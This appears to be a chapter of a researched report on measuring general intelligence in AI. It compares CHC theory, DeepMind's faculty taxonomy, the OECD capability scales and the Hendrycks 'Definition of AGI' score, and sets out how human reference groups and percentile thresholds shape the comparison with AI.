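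In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom object to the merger partly for this reason. They also doubt that clinicians should interpret scores for separate broad abilities. In Carroll's model, 47% of the variance in the sum of the two verbal tests above comes from the general factor, 35% from verbal ability, and 18% from what is specific to each test. A low verbal score may therefore have little to do with verbal ability. In *Deconstructing CHC* (2019), published in the same journal issue, John Wasserman also challenges the theory's standing.

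These criticisms apply more to the number of levels and the use of the scores than to the broad abilities, many of which have been found in study after study. For AI, a bigger problem is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. Nearly every healthy adult can remember some of what happened yesterday, so a test of whether people can do this at all would have almost no variance for a factor to explain. AI systems may well differ from people, and from one another, in such abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that many current systems learn only during training or within a single session.

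### Cognitive science and DeepMind's ten faculties

Psychologists and neuroscientists can tell abilities apart without relying on differences among healthy people. For example, some people with amnesia can learn and retain a skill, such as reading mirror-reversed words, without remembering practising it. Learning skills and learning facts must therefore be at least partly separate abilities, even if they correlate closely in everyone else.

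Burnell and colleagues, who wrote their taxonomy at Google DeepMind, draw on patient studies like this as well as on experiments, brain imaging and computer models. They list eight basic faculties:

- Perception is taking in images, sound and text.
- Generation is producing text, speech, movements and computer actions.
- Attention is focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- Learning is acquiring knowledge or skills from experience, study or instruction.
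- Memory is storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing one's own abilities and limits, and monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions are the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, such as planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks.

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, use several of the eight together.

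The taxonomy is based on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. For example, Burnell and colleagues classify memory by what a system has to remember: facts, events, skills, and things it intends to do later. They avoid psychologists' usual division into short-term and long-term memory because it describes how the human brain works, and a computer need not work the same way. An evaluator can therefore test any system without examining its internal design, even if the company keeps that design secret.

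They do not always follow this rule. Their definition of reasoning says that automatic pattern matching would not typically count, yet nobody can tell from a correct answer alone whether a system reasoned or matched a pattern. They also list generating internal thoughts, though they concede that these may be impossible to evaluate. A consistent definition would drop both conditions and rely on problems unlike anything in the training data.

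Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to record it for every faculty. They leave out creativity because the quality of a new idea is hard to judge objectively, and because novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. Some parts of creativity, such as producing many distinct ideas, are included under executive functions. They also leave out what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, although they consider it critical for safety. This distinction resembles the one between adaptive behaviour and IQ.

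Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their ten faculties are a hypothesis. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but note that researchers have not yet demonstrated these links. They also offer no evidence that the ten faculties are separable in AI systems, as they are in patients.

### A contest to fill the gaps

A list of domains is of little use without tests for them. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps elsewhere. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to fill gaps in five domains: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build a benchmark. Half of the $200,000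 prize fund was for the two best entries in each of the five tracks, and the other half was for four grand prizes. Results were due on 1 June.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the track prizes for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-designer zxsimon, describes a farming game in which the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Partway through, the goal changes. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. In the other set of games, the player has to work out which creatures beat which, and some versions reverse the answer midway. Five people who tried these games found them easy, while some leading models struggled.

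These failures look like failures of executive function, since the model detected the problem and continued anyway. But zxsimon concedes that Turn Bench doesn't closely match real work and hasn't been shown to give stable results when the prompts change. The contest produced at least one clever test of executive function, but the test's construct validity has not yet been established.

zxsimon found metacognition harder, got stuck on it, and turned to executive functions. A model's stated confidence may have no bearing on what it does next. A betting game avoids this problem by letting the model answer or abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a player maximizing its expected score should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The model's choices therefore reveal its confidence if it understands the game and tries to maximize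 its score.

### Expert descriptions and the OECD scales

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, drew its domains from the abilities people use at work and in daily life. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts wrote nine scales, the AI Capability Indicators, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD released them as a beta version in June 2025. An OECD technical report contains a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

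Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 is full human ability. On the manipulation scale, as the OECD describes it, a level 1 robot moves cereal boxes from positions it has been taught. Level 2 is putting toy blocks into a container, level 3 is setting a table, level 4 is unloading a dishwasher, and level 5 includes helping a person get dressed.

The experts used formal tests where these existed and their own judgement where they did not. For vision, they examined 120 applications and found about half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. Social interaction had few benchmarks, so they analysed a handful of well-known systems. The OECD published these ratings, which describe the state of the art in November 2024.

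| Scale | Level | Leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, social robots |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs based on explicit logic |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
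| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and industrial robots |

No single system has all the scores in the table. Language models on their own were at level 2 for creativity, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* rated them at level 1 for problem solving.

Averaging the column would be misleading. The OECD explains that every rating is a 2 or a 3 because the experts built the scales with past achievements at the bottom and remaining challenges at the top, so the mean of 2.4 out of 5 doesn't mean that AI is almost halfway to human ability. The levels also don't match across scales. Language models' tendency to make things up should disappear at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge that might prevent it appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. Some scales compare AI with average people, and others compare it with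 experts.

The ratings are now two years old and predate most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A level 1 rating for language models' problem solving cannot describe GPT-6 Astra, given its results in expert mathematics. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. A working paper published since then, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares the nine capabilities with what each occupation requires, and finds the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work. Those results may be out of date if the underlying ratings are old.

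The level descriptions should last longer than the ratings. A minister who has never heard of a benchmark can understand "can unload a dishwasher", and the phrase will mean the same in ten years. People can also check the claim by having a robot unload a dishwasher.

### What each list includes

The table compares the full version of CHC theory with the other two lists.

| | CHC theory | DeepMind taxonomy | OECD indicators |
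|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Broad ability, rarely in IQ tests | Part of generation | Two scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence |
| Social skill | Emotional intelligence, provisionally | Composite faculty | Own scale |
| Speed | Several broad abilities | Left out, but recorded for every faculty | No scale, though time limits matter in manipulation |
| Metacognition | Left out | Own faculty | Own scale, with critical thinking |
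| Creativity | Narrow abilities within retrieval | Left out, partly covered by executive functions | Own scale |
| Attention | Narrow ability within working memory | Own faculty | No scale |

Most of the differences between the lists come from the evidence behind each one. Speed is prominent in CHC theory because people differ in it reliably and it is easy to measure with a stopwatch. The OECD's list includes physical skills because the OECD wanted to know which jobs AI could do, and many jobs involve manual work. Metacognition is missing from CHC theory partly because traditional test batteries seldom include questions about how sure people are of their answers.

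The choice of domains can determine how general a system looks. Movement makes up two of the OECD's nine scales, one part of one of DeepMind's ten faculties, and none of a typical IQ battery. A language model that answers quickly and well but has no body would therefore lose many points in an equal-weighted average of the OECD's scales, but hardly any in an equal-weighted average of DeepMind's faculties.

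### Tasks that draw on several domains

Writing tests for any of the three lists is difficult because hardly any task uses only one ability. To solve an arithmetic word problem, a child has to understand the sentence, work out which operation to use and hold the numbers in mind. Accordingly, in the publisher's preferred model of the WISC-V, a widely used IQ test for children, the arithmetic subtest loads on three factors: verbal comprehension, fluid reasoning and working memory.

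The lists also disagree on where some tasks belong. Mental rotation is a standard test of visual processing in CHC theory, but Burnell and colleagues use it as an example of working memory, which they place under executive functions rather than memory. They put pattern puzzles under problem solving, but in CHC theory these are the classic test of fluid reasoning. They also note that other researchers often count the control of attention as an executive function. If a system failed at mental rotation, the evaluator's choice of list would determine which domain showed the weakness.

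The OECD chose to rate capabilities instead of work tasks partly because a single task typically demands several skills, but several of its scales also combine skills. Social interaction includes aspects of language, problem solving and physical embodiment. Robotic intelligence includes nearly all the other capabilities, and the language scale has separate dimensions for knowledge, reasoning and learning. One flaw can therefore lower several ratings. For example, the OECD cites false statements by language models as a reason for not rating them higher in both language and problem solving. It lists overlap among the scales as a problem it still has to fix.

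Shared demands also create correlations between domains, as in Thomson's sampling theory. Suppose that memory, reasoning and reading are three unrelated abilities, each with a variance of 1, and that both the memory test and the reasoning test come with long written instructions:

$$\text{memory test} = 0.8\,M + 0.6\,L, \qquad \text{reasoning test} = 0.8\,R + 0.6\,L.$$

Here $M$ is memory, $R$ is reasoning and $L$ is reading. The two tests correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 even though memory and reasoning do not correlate. An analyst could mistake the effect of reading the instructions for a general factor. Averaging the two scores would also count reading twice, even though reading is not on the list.

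Failure on a task that mixes several abilities is hard to interpret. Suppose a task has three steps, each needing a different ability, and the steps succeed or fail independently. A system that succeeds at the steps 90%, 90% and 50% of the time completes the whole task in about 41% of attempts, and so does a system that succeeds at each step 74% of the time, although only the first has a weakness that stands out. Success is more informative, because a system that nearly always completes the task must be good at all three steps, unless it can bypass one of them, for example by searching the web. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of how well it searches.

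Experimental psychologists deal with mixed tasks by giving two versions that differ in only one demand. An evaluator might give the same questions with a short text and then with a long one, and take the drop in the score as a measure of memory. Reading, vocabulary and the format of the answers affect both versions and largely cancel out. The price is precision. If the two versions have equal variances, the reliability of the difference between them is

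$$\frac{\text{average reliability} - r}{1 - r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the versions. Two versions with reliabilities of 0.9 that correlate at 0.8 yield a difference with a reliability of only 0.5. The better the versions match, the noisier the difference becomes. Evaluators of AI can partly make up for this with many more questions than any person would sit through.

Lothian took this approach in another entry in the Kaggle contest, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, asking models to draw up staff rotas and comparing each one with the best possible rota, which a conventional program can compute. The rotas ranged from 105 to 3,360 slots. Average scores across all the models fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small rotas to 58.3 on medium and 28.6 on large ones. Since the task was the same at every size, models that did well on small rotas and badly on large ones had not simply misunderstood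 it.

The ranking changed with the size of the rota. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 97.7 to 88.1 on small rotas but lost by 31.2 to 47.6 on large ones. Lothian regards the benchmark as isolating planning from general reasoning, but a larger rota has more rules and names to keep track of, so limits in attention or working memory could also contribute to the lower scores. DeepMind's list places both at least partly under executive functions, so the result is reasonable evidence about that broad domain but much weaker evidence about planning.

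## The AGI score based on ten human cognitive abilities

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published a detailed scheme for scoring AI using a theory of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility means breadth across abilities, and proficiency means depth in each. The scheme takes ten abilities from CHC theory and makes each worth up to 10 points, so a system with all 100 points would count as an AGI. It leaves out physical skills, and it also leaves out economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

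Hendrycks and colleagues give the ability to solve unfamiliar problems 10 points, the same as speed. Although this ability predicts people's performance on many other mental tests, it may not do so for AI systems, so they don't give it extra weight. Their total is therefore an index and doesn't depend on the ten abilities having a common cause.

### Where the hundred points go

Each ability consists of narrower abilities, each worth a fixed number of points. The table shows the division of points and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

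| Ability | Division of the ten points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
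| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative 4, meaningful 3, verbatim 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
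| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Theory of mind is working out what other people believe, and adaptation is noticing that an unstated rule has changed. A hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact. The paper gives GPT-5's total as 58% in some places and 57% in others, because the summary table lists 5 points for working memory but the detailed scores add up to 4.

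The ten abilities have equal weights, but the narrower abilities within them do not. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, as much as deduction, planning and adaptation together. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth 1 point each.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from visual processing, auditory processing, and the parts of working memory that use images or sound. GPT-4 scored zero on these because the scheme treats it as a text-only model. A good part of the rise therefore reflects new kinds of input and output rather than better thinking.

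Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, 10 were for memory storage, 7 for speed and 4 for hallucinations. Another 16 were for visual processing, auditory processing, and working memory for images and sound. It probably lost 2 more under reasoning because of poor vision. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Two of its 4 points are for puzzles shown as pictures and 2 are for puzzles described in words. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that models did worse than most people on the pictures, while the best models did better than most people on the descriptions. Khoja is also one of the definition's 33 authors. They also mention an engineer who enlarged a different set of visual puzzles without changing the logic and found that models did much worse. If the problem is seeing rather than reasoning,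 one weakness lowers the score in several domains, and vision counts for more than its nominal 10%.

### Visual processing, from task to score

Perception is worth 4 points and covers five tasks: recognising images, captioning them, spotting what is odd or missing in them, captioning short videos, and judging whether a video is anomalous or implausible. A system proficient at one task gets 2 points, and a system proficient at all five gets 4. The rule includes no score for proficiency at two, three or four tasks, so a system proficient at four presumably gets 2.

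Some of these tasks have a benchmark with a pass mark. For image recognition, a system needs over 85% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 90% on a harder variant. For recognising implausible videos, it needs over 85% on IntPhys 2, a test of whether a system can tell if the events in a video could physically happen. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, according to Khoja and Hiscott, which is enough to explain why GPT-5 got 2 points for perception instead of 4.

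Generation is worth 3 points, one each for simple images, complicated images and simple videos. GPT-5 got 2 points. The examples include a golden retriever in a park, a horse with eight legs, and a grizzly bear catching a fish. Few well-educated adults could produce a realistic picture of any of these, let alone a video. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI generates an image by direct computation, whereas a person imagines it or draws it with tools. They treat the output as a proxy for imagination.

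The 2 points for visual reasoning are all or nothing. A system has to score above 80% on every one of five benchmarks:

- SPACE tests spatial reasoning.
- SpatialViz-Bench tests mental rotation and folding.
- CharXiv tests the reading of charts and figures.
- ERQA tests reasoning about physical actions, such as which way to pull a zip.
- ClockBench tests telling the time from a clock face.

The Center for AI Safety ran part of SPACE on GPT-5, which scored 70.8%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had scored 43.8%, and people average 88.9%. GPT-5 received no credit for the improvement of 27 percentage points because its score was still below the pass mark.

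The last point is for spatial scanning, which includes tracing a path through a maze, counting the people in a picture and finding Waldo in a crowd. A system has to be good at all of these tasks, and there is no benchmark for them. GPT-5 also scored 0 here, so its total for visual processing was 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4.

### Long-term memory storage, from task to score

This domain tests whether a system can take in new information and keep it. The evaluator presents the material in one session and asks about it in another, so that the system can't reread the conversation. The evaluator also switches off external tools such as internet search. In most of the examples, the system has 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences between the two sessions.

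Associative memory is worth 4 points. Two are for linking different kinds of material, such as names with faces or voices. One is for remembering a user's preferences and corrections without a reminder, such as always using the Oxford comma. The last is for carrying out a procedure the system has been taught, such as encrypting a message with an invented cipher.

Meaningful memory is worth 3 points, one each for recalling the gist of a 3,000-word story, the gist of a film, and the content and order of past conversations. Verbatim memory is also worth 3 points, for reproducing a short sequence such as a phone number or a limerick, a set of 10 to 20 words or images, and the layout of a diagram.

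The word list is one of the few tasks here with a numerical pass mark. Recall (the share of the list that the system names) and precision (the share of its answers that were on the list) should both be at least 90%. If the list has 20 words and a system names 18 of them plus one wrong word, its recall is 90% and its precision is 95%, so it passes. With three wrong words instead of one, its precision drops to 86% and it fails.

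GPT-4 and GPT-5 got no points for any of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a language model on its own would fail. Each call to the model starts from scratch, and the only new information it can use is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Developers get around this by adding memory systems, which store information outside the model and put relevant parts back into the window later.

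The score of zero therefore depends on whether such a store counts as an external tool. The rules give internet search as an example of a tool but don't mention saved notes. A system allowed to keep notes could probably manage the phone number and the Oxford comma easily, but recognising a voice two days later would be harder unless it could also store the recording.

### Pass marks and the grader's judgement

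Hendrycks and colleagues define their scheme by tasks, and they usually treat passing a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for earning the points. For example, the hallucination test requires a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, without internet access. A system could meet this threshold by declining to answer every question, which would not show that its memory was precise. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions and got none of the 4 points, as would any system with a rate of 5% or higher.

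For some tasks, a good result on one test is enough, as long as the grader checks that the system hasn't memorised the answers and can handle small changes to the questions. More than 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, earns both points for arithmetic. Top marks in the US Advanced Placement exams for any two of physics, chemistry and biology earn both points for science.

Many other tasks have no benchmark, including counting the letters in a word, speaking naturally, judging music, and nearly everything in memory storage. For these, the paper gives examples and leaves the score to the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders' scores to differ, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

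This flexibility lets graders use better tests as they appear and avoid those that developers have trained their models on. But it makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how closely two graders agree, whereas the publisher of the Vineland reports this for its interviewers. Outsiders also can't repeat the induction test exactly, because its puzzles are private.

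*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, rates this one highly because its domains are fixed in advance, so a developer can't drop one after seeing a poor result. However, CHC theory determines only the domains. The weights and the adaptation of the tests to AI came later, and the evidence for the theory doesn't extend to them. The paper also finds it unclear whether a system has to use any of these abilities on its own initiative or only when asked.

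### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model under this scheme. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still had results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which came out in November 2026, still takes its domain scores from the original paper. The Center for AI Safety ranks newer models on a public dashboard, but its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes separate averages for text, vision and risk, not the ten abilities. The closest thing to an update is Todd's guess, in *Do we already have AGI?*, that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5 when it runs as an agent, especially on memory, but probably wouldn't reach 100%.

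GPT-6 Astra's most impressive results would hardly change the total AGI score. Its 97.6% on expert mathematics would add nothing, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics. Its results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, are most relevant to adaptation, which is worth 1 point. The scheme tests adaptation with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as related to ARC-AGI-3.

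Several published results suggest that visual reasoning was still weak in newer models:

- Models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still can't reliably tell the time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Failing ClockBench is enough to lose both points for visual reasoning.
- People score about 82% on SpatialViz-Bench and models score far lower, according to Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench*. These figures come from the benchmark's own paper, so they may not include the latest models.
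- MindCube tests whether a system can work out a scene's layout from a few views, and has a pass mark of 90% under working memory. GPT-5 scored 59.7%. Epoch AI reports about 95% for people, on a subset of the questions, and far lower scores for leading models.

None of these results is for Astra specifically, so its score for visual reasoning remains an open question.

The evidence on memory is mixed. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey from August, finds that added memory systems substantially improve how much an AI retains and how well it handles long tasks. But keeping track of a changing situation over a long period is still difficult, and the cost rises as tasks get more complex. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, points out that Astra invents its own notation for unfamiliar problems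 and then loses it when the task ends. A person who invented a useful notation would probably remember it the next day, and the memory domain is supposed to measure this kind of learning.

Khoja and Hiscott thought in 2025 that memory storage would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, and that ordinary research and engineering would fix the rest. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

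### Capability contortions

A system can sometimes use a strong ability to make up for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a capability contortion and argue that it makes AI look more general than it is.

A long context window can make up for missing long-term memory. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the window, and the model will answer questions as if it had worked on the code for months. In the scheme's terms, the model is using working memory in place of memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't scale to tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that real long-term memory might come from a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it learns.

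In the other case, search makes up for unreliable recall. A model that would otherwise make up an answer can search for one and add the result to its context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experiences that it can update.

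One reply is that people also use tools to make up for weak abilities. Someone with a poor memory who keeps a good diary still turns up to appointments, and the people they meet don't mind how they remembered. 吴 (2026) makes a similar point about Astra in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, arguing that memory, tools and the software around a model can all be part of an intelligent system, because nobody uses the bare model in practice. But a score for the whole system shouldn't be presented as a score for the model.

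The scheme treats search as a contortion and bans it from most knowledge and memory tests, but inconsistently allows it for questions on current affairs, which a well-educated adult would usually answer from memory.

One way to make progress is to look for tasks on which the workaround fails. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes a simple case. In an invented example of it, an agent has notes on who supplied each part of a machine, who approved each supplier, who trained each approver and who manages each trainer. A part is faulty, and someone asks who manages the trainer of the person who approved its supplier. The answer requires four notes, so if the agent can bring only three into its context, it can't be sure of answering correctly.

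This is a limit on capacity, not a fundamental limit of notes. The paper accepts that the agent could close the gap by searching again for the missing note, or its developer could close it by enlarging the window. It also accepts that the example doesn't prove that a model trained on the same facts would do better.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides some evidence by reporting the model's scores and costs in two set-ups, one with only the notes it chose to keep and one with its reasoning preserved.

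| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

These figures partly support both sides. Notes were a poor substitute for the model's full reasoning, as Hendrycks and colleagues might have expected. But preserving that reasoning also uses context to make up for missing long-term memory, and it worked almost perfectly at a lower cost, so the contortion was not inefficient, at least in this test. The test can't show whether the same method would work over weeks, because the model only has to remember what happened within one environment.

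The reply seems right for anyone deciding whether to use a system, since an assistant that completes a month of work with the help of notes has still done the work. The worry about contortions matters more for forecasting, because a method that works for an hour may fail over a month, and someone who mistook it for real memory wouldn't expect the failure. An evaluator could give the memory tests with and without saved notes, and lengthen the delay until the notes are no longer enough.

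### Limits the authors concede

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. Some questions on culture are specific to the United States. The knowledge tests cover only a selection of subjects, and the score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI could automate. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable and would change the results.

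A score of 100% is a higher bar than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, which takes more than a college degree. For example, full marks for induction require a result at or above the 90th percentile of a human population. Many well-educated adults would miss that and so score below 100%.

The paper's most important concession is that the total score can hide a severe weakness. The paper compares intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but adding up the ten scores lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and its amnesia would still severely limit what it could do. The paper therefore recommends publishing a system's ten separate scores along with the total.

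## Comparing AI systems with people on the same tests

Most pass marks in *A Definition of AGI* are fixed percentages, which don't show how many people would reach them. Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol for giving people and AI systems the same tasks and reporting where the system's scores rank among the people's.

An evaluator starts by giving the system a broad set of tasks for each of DeepMind's ten faculties. The tasks should be held out, meaning the system has never seen them, and a third party should check both the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because a system may do badly at multiple choice for reasons unrelated to the faculty. The tasks should range in difficulty from easy for people to the limits of what people can do.

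The evaluator then gives the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school, in the United States). They require this schooling because real-world tasks often depend on knowledge and skills from formal education.

The last stage is to give every person and the system one score per faculty, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each. A system that beats 620 of 1,000 people in reasoning and 340 in memory is at the 62nd percentile in reasoning and the 34th in memory. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with hypothetical systems.

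### How many people would pass

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Far fewer than half of all people are above the median in all ten faculties, and far fewer than 1% are at the 99th percentile in all ten. The exact share depends on how closely the faculties correlate. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates at $r$, the share of people above all ten medians is

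$$\int \phi(g)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{r}\,g}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{10} dg,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a point. Here $g$ is the part of a person's scores that all ten faculties share. The expression in $\Phi$ is the chance that someone with that $g$ is above the median in one faculty, and the tenth power makes it all ten.

At $r = 0.5$, each score can be written as a random number for that faculty minus a random number shared by all ten faculties. A person is above every median only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven, and the chance of that is 1 in 11.

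| Correlation between faculties | Above the median in all ten | At the 99th percentile or higher in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 1 in 14 million |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 1 in 106,000 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1 in 5,500 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 100 |

The first principal component of a human test battery usually explains 40 to 60% of the variance. In a battery of ten equally correlated tests, each pair would then have a correlation between 0.33 and 0.56, and about 4 to 11% of people would score above the median on all ten.

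The median is a poor threshold for identifying cognitive weaknesses. If scores in the ten faculties have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, ten people in eleven fall below the median in at least one, and it would be strange to say that they all have significant weaknesses. A lower threshold, such as the 5th percentile, would work better. At the same correlation, about three-quarters of people are above it in all ten faculties, so a system that fell below it in any faculty would be unusual by human standards.

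Burnell and colleagues also write that a system above all ten medians can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. At the same correlation, a system exactly at all ten medians would beat about 9% of people in every faculty and lose to another 9% in every faculty. It would beat each of the remaining 82% in some faculties and lose to them in others.

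A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would probably be a better all-rounder than anyone in an evaluator's sample of 1,000 people. Even so, about 7% of people would beat it in at least one faculty.

### Which people to compare with

The same score, such as an AI system's 70% on a hypothetical test of legal reasoning, can look excellent or mediocre depending on which group of people it is compared with.

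| Reference group | Mean | Standard deviation | System's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 40% | 15 | 98th |
| University graduates | 55% | 13 | 88th |
| Practising lawyers | 80% | 8 | 11th |

Someone asking whether AI has the general abilities of a human being would want the first row, and someone deciding whether to replace a lawyer would want the last. DeepMind compares AI with adults who have upper secondary education, which is a slightly higher standard than all adults. Hendrycks and colleagues use a still higher standard, the "well-educated adult".

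The human reference group is often whoever took the test. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on helping models with visual games and puzzles, lists the reference groups for four benchmarks: members of the public, 106 people recruited online, 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, and two computer science graduate students. A chart with a single "human level" line for all four would mix very different groups, and two students are too few to calculate percentiles.

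ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, has unusually good human data. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes testing 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Nobody told them the study had to do with AI, and each person had one attempt at each game they played. Most games had about ten players, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

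ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments is true of people collectively, but a typical person does much worse. On the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

The scoring also requires choosing a human baseline. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system's score on a level is the square of $h/a$, where $a is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is the human baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Very efficient play earns a small bonus, unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more.

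The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 used to be the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median player because a single lucky run could set the old baseline. The median includes only people who completed the level, so 100% is still well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 38.3% on those games in the company's preferred set-up, about 62 points below the official human baseline and 10 points below the average tester.

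### Testing a model or a whole system

GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% with only its own notes and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved between moves. The model got these scores at different levels of reasoning effort, so the gap is not due only to the set-up.

A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by failing more than a third of the games and matching the baseline in the rest. The second seems closer to the truth, since ARC Prize observed that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

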